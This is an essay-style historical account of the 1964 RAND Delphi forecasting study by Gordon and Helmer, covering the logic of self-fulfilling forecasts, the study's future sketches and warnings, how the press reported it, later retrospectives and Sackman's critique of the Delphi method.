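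A forecast can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If someone with great authority announces that the economy is in excellent condition, businesses may gain confidence and the economy may improve. If he announces that the United States is about to lose the race to the Moon, Americans may redouble their efforts and win it. Gordon and Helmer emphatically denied that publishing their own panels' answers would change history. (By 1967 Helmer was writing about the role of technological forecasts in shaping society's future.) But they took seriously the claim that forecasts that affect their own outcomes are circular. If stating a probability changes it, it may seem that no honest forecaster could state the right one.

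They replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the announcement. Let *e* be the probability of an event if nobody publishes a forecast, and let *f*(*x*) be its probability after someone announces a probability of *x*. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*x*) = *e* for every *x*. As *x* rises, *f*(*x*) rises if the forecast is self-fulfilling and falls if it is self-defeating. A forecast is consistent if the event's probability after the announcement equals the announced probability, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*.

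As an invented example, suppose the chance of a war is 30 percent without a forecast, and that frightened governments cut it by 2 points for every 10 points in the published figure. The chance after a forecast of *x* is then *f*(*x*) = 0.30 − 0.2*x*. A forecast of 30 percent will be wrong, because the chance then drops to 24 percent. The consistent forecast is the solution of 0.30 − 0.2*x* = *x*, which is *x* = 0.25. If the forecaster announces 25 percent, governments cut the chance by 5 points, from 30 percent to the 25 percent forecast.

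Gordon and Helmer held that there is always a value *x* for which the probability after the announcement, *f*(*x*), equals the announced probability *x*, and they illustrated this with smooth curves. The general argument requires *f* to be continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never makes the probability jump. Since *f*(*x*) is a probability, *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1. The curve therefore starts on or above the line *y* = *x* and ends on or below it, so if it is continuous it must meet the line somewhere.

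If the chance of war does not change continuously with the announced forecast, a self-defeating forecast may have no value that stays correct once announced. Suppose that governments ignore any announced risk below 20 percent, which leaves the chance of war at 30 percent, but respond to an announced risk of 20 percent or more with measures that cut the chance to 10 percent. Any announcement below 20 percent is then too low, and any announcement of 20 percent or more is too high.

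Self-fulfilling forecasts pose a different problem because more than one value may be consistent. If depositors rush to withdraw their money whenever they hear that a bank will probably fail, a forecast of 5 percent and a forecast of 90 percent might both turn out to be right. By choosing between them, the forecaster would help decide whether the bank survived. A self-defeating forecast has only one consistent value if the probability of the event falls continuously as the published forecast rises.

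After writing this argument, Gordon and Helmer learned that the social scientist Herbert Simon had published a similar and more detailed one in 1954, and they credited him in a footnote. Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast when voters might react to it by switching to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a later survey experiment, found that people were more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls, and found no sign of an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published results differ on how strong the two effects are.

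The mathematics shows only that a consistent forecast can exist. To find it, a respondent would have to know how people would react to every figure the experimenters might publish. In a Delphi study, the published figure is also the group's median, which no single respondent controls.

The argument also gives no one a reason to answer honestly. A member of the war panel who believed the risk was 20 percent might say 40 percent to alarm governments, or overstate the benefits of a policy he wanted them to adopt. Gordon and Helmer accepted that respondents might be tempted to do this, and might have to choose between doing what they thought was right and saying what they thought was true. Using the median limits how far one exaggerated answer can move the result, but it gives little protection if many members exaggerate in the same direction.

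## How the report was published, reported and criticised

The P in P-2982 stands for "paper", a less formal kind of RAND publication than a report. RAND explains in its catalogue entry for another paper, Neiswender's *The Exploration of the Future* (1967), that the series ran from 1948 to 2003 and contained speeches, memorials and derivative research. Authors usually wrote papers on their own time, and RAND did not require rigorous peer review. The forecasting study's title page has the series' standard disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and should not be taken as those of RAND or as the official policy of its sponsors. RAND reproduced papers "as a courtesy" to its staff.

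A federal clearinghouse for scientific and technical documents handled copies of the study. In 1966, Basic Books of New York printed the text under its original title on pages 44 to 96 of Helmer's book *Social Technology*.

Gordon later called the paper a RAND "best seller" (his quotation marks), but he gave no figures for copies sold or sent out. He may have meant only that an unusual number of people asked for it.

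### The world in 1984, 2000 and 2100

Gordon and Helmer combined the six panels' answers into short sketches of the world at three dates. In 1984, surgeons would routinely transplant organs and implant artificial ones, schools would use sophisticated teaching machines, and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, large ocean farms and factories making synthetic protein would help feed the world, and laboratories would have created primitive artificial life. By 2100, people might live past 100 and grow new limbs, and a ship might be travelling to another solar system, perhaps with its passengers in a long coma.

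For 1984 and 2000, the authors wrote almost entirely in flat statements about what "will" be the case. The only probability they gave was for a third world war. The panels had been much less certain, as these examples show:

| Sketch | Gordon and Helmer's statement | Panel's median and quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Personality-control drugs will be widespread and widely accepted | 1983 (1980–2000) |
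| 2000 | Manufacture of rocket fuel on the Moon will be in progress | 1990 (1980–2020) |
| 2000 | Correction of hereditary defects will be possible | 2000 (1990–2010), for some defects |
| 2000 | Commercial rocket transport around the globe will exist | 2000 (1985–never) |
| 2100 | A link between brain and computer is "a distinct possibility" | 2010 (1985–2600) and 2020 (1990–never) |

The sketch of 2000 presented commercial rocket transport as an accomplished fact because the space panel's median date for it was 2000, even though at least a quarter of the panel thought it would never happen. The automation panel's median date for the brain link was only ten years later, but this put the link in the sketch of 2100, which Gordon and Helmer wrote much more cautiously.

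Combining the items made the sketches even less likely to be right. If ten developments each had a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2000, and none affected the others, the chance that all ten would arrive was only about 3 percent. Some developments would have made others more likely, which improves the odds, but a reader could accept all the panels' medians and still expect the sketch as a whole to be wrong.

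Gordon and Helmer attached cautions to their forecasts, but mostly outside the pages on 1984 and 2000, so anyone who copied out only those pages would have omitted most of them. On the first page they defined forecasting as mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one. Before presenting the results, they asked readers to treat them with some reservation and remarked that a wiser group of experimenters could have obtained more reliable predictions. In their conclusions they warned against relying too much on any of the forecasts, because the panels were small, expertise varied and unforeseeable breakthroughs might intervene. They gave only the sketch of 2100 its own warning, explaining that the panels had reached no consensus about that date and that they were recording what thoughtful people found conceivable.

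### Four warnings

After the sketches, Gordon and Helmer listed ideas that had surprised them, such as nations claiming territory on the sea floor and people treating computers as colleagues. They then gave four warnings that they thought the panels' answers implied. One was about the risk of war. Another was that energy, food and raw materials might become abundant too late for the growing population, or that governments might fail to agree on how to share them. They thought solving this problem would also help prevent wars.

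Gordon and Helmer's longest warning was about automation. They thought an automated economy might need only the most able people to manage it, while robots took over many services. Most people might become "economically useless", and earning a living might become a privilege. Society might have to protect service jobs from automation, raise their status and invent leisure activities that gave people's lives new meaning.

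The warning went well beyond what the automation panel had said. Only a third of the panel's members had expected social upheaval, and Gordon and Helmer did not mention in it that the panel had rejected protecting service jobs as a remedy.

The last warning was about eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by selection. Gordon and Helmer expected that within a generation or two it would be possible to extend the lives of selected people and to control heredity through genetic engineering. They considered the dangers of mismanaging these powers too obvious to spell out, so they did not discuss who would do the selecting. The science panel's final question had covered only the correction of some hereditary defects.

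### What the public heard

By 1967 newspapers had covered the study enough to bother Brownlee Haydon, RAND's assistant to the president for communications. In *The Year 2000*, Haydon (1967) told a Detroit audience that, whatever they might have read, the study was a test of the Delphi technique and its predictions were "merely an interesting by-product". This was not quite right either, because one of Gordon and Helmer's two stated purposes was to assess long-range trends and their effects on society.

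Haydon then recited most of the sketches of 1984 and 2000, nearly word for word. He left out the odds of war and the ranges of dates, and told his listeners that the panels had reached a consensus on the items for 2000. He added that he found some of these items hard to accept, and that experts had often been wrong. Later in the talk he used the physicist Lloyd Berkner's projection of a world population of 7.4 billion in 2000, without comparing it with the panel's 5.1 billion. The actual population was about halfway between the two.

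A much larger audience had read about the study the year before in Time's *The Futurists* (1966), an essay on people who studied the future professionally. Its writer reported that "82 scientists agreed" that there would be a permanent base on the Moon long before 2000 and that people would have flown past Venus and landed on Mars. But the whole study had 82 respondents, fewer than a third of whom were physical or social scientists. The forecasts came from the space panel, which returned only 18 questionnaires in the last round, and the dates were that panel's medians rather than a unanimous verdict.

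Time kept one important qualification, that forecasters could not predict the timing or nature of pure inventions and basic breakthroughs. But it gave no medians or ranges, and it presented the forecasts as part of a general vision of a future in which people would control their environment, their own brains and their own evolution.

Interest in the Delphi technique did not necessarily mean interest in this study. In June 1966 the French magazine *Réalités* published an article about an international conference it had organised on life in the twenty-first century, and Neiswender translated it for RAND. RAND's summary lists Delphi among the forecasting methods the article described, but does not mention the 1964 panels or their dates. *Réalités* proposed national and international institutes for prediction and planning, and this proposal did not depend on whether the panels' forecasts were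 right.

The journalist Edward Cornish, who founded the World Future Society, came to the subject partly through RAND. In *The Search for Foresight*, Cornish (2007) recalls learning of RAND's work on scenarios and "Delphi polling" from photocopies of scholars' papers sent by a friend who worked for Xerox. He says the name of his newsletter, *The Futurist*, came from Time's essay. When he sent out the first issue in 1966, Helmer replied that it photocopied well and he was passing it round RAND. Asimov and Clarke, both respondents in the 1964 study, also wrote to him. Cornish's account is good evidence that Helmer and Delphi influenced the new field, but he does not trace his own interest to the panels' forecasts.

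### Looking back from 2020

In the 2020 RAND article, Bauman wrote that one panelist had predicted the ability to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground, and that Gordon and Helmer were surprised when the other experts did not reject this. The idea about the troops comes from a list of military uses that Gordon and Helmer labelled as their own extrapolation, not from a panelist. They were surprised only that the science panel did not reject the control of gravity.

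At least half the panel expected gravity to be controlled eventually, so this wasn't one person's eccentric prediction either. Bauman made a similar mistake about animals, writing that one expert expected people to breed superintelligent apes and cetaceans for low-grade labour. The panel's item said "intelligent", not "superintelligent", and 2020 was the median of the whole panel's answers. Time had made the opposite mistake by presenting a divided panel as 82 scientists in agreement.

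She also noted that there was still no worldwide universal income. The closest forecast in the report was for international agreements guaranteeing everyone an economic minimum. Its median date was 2024, so it was not yet due in 2020.

In his handbook chapter, after what he called a cursory review, Gordon listed thirteen forecasts as on target and five as big misses, including fusion power and the landing on Mars. The implied success rate of 72 percent does not come from a fair sample. All thirteen hits come from the science panel's list, and the misses do not include the universal language or the commercial rockets that he and Helmer had put in their sketch of 2000. He also counted forecasts as hits without comparing the dates, on which the panels had spent most of their effort.

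### Sackman's attack on the technique

RAND itself published the harshest criticism of Delphi, a formal report paid for by the Air Force and titled *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the technique with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for questionnaires and experiments on people. He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

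Sackman argued that Delphi experimenters chose their experts unsystematically and asked vague questions, and that respondents gave snap judgments on complex issues. He attributed what the experimenters called consensus to group suggestion. He also cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. If this held for long-range forecasts, it would remove the main reason for recruiting experts. Most seriously, he saw no reason to trust the accuracy of Delphi forecasts unless researchers tested the questions against facts they could check independently.

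Much of this applies to the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer did not explain how they chose their experts, asked ambiguous questions, and found a consensus on weather forecasts after asking for dates only once. Sackman also asked whether it was misleading to chart only the middle half of the answers, as they had done throughout. The omitted half would have included anyone with an unusual but correct view.

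Sackman's complaint that Delphi had almost no critical literature is less fair to this study, because Gordon and Helmer had criticised their own procedure at length and proposed a programme of research to improve it. They proposed, among other things, comparing how far social pressure and persuasive reasoning each caused opinions to converge, which is very close to what Sackman wanted to know.

He suggested that most Delphi results were probably unreliable, but acknowledged that he had not proved it. He did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, such as simulation or trend extrapolation, because that would have taken about ten times as much work.

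Sackman recommended using more rigorous questionnaires instead of Delphi. A better questionnaire could have established more exactly what physicists in 1964 believed about fusion power, but it could not have made up for their not knowing when fusion would work. Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi as an improvement on unrecorded guesswork, and Sackman's evidence did not settle whether it was.

Defenders of Delphi replied in 1975 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had misunderstood Delphi's purpose, which was to reach considered judgments, not to collect data. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but objected to condemning the method for its bad applications. Helmer also continued to support Delphi, and wrote the foreword to a new handbook on it published that year.

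In his later chapter, Gordon conceded that one panel's results do not predict how a larger population, or even a different Delphi panel, would answer. He thought a study's value lay in the ideas it produced, including the arguments for extreme positions. This answers the objection that Delphi results may not be repeatable, but it also means a median date records only what one group thought. Judged by its arguments, the 1964 study is weaker than its long lists of forecasts suggest, because the experimenters had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority views.

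Researchers did not follow Sackman's advice. A September 2008 search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, found 105 that matched the phrase "Delphi study", with health sciences by far the largest field. In one study that Gordon describes, 28 experts from 12 countries used the technique to agree on standard definitions of low back pain. Agreement was the aim because the researchers needed a definition that everyone would use, but a panel that agrees on a date for fusion power can still be wrong.
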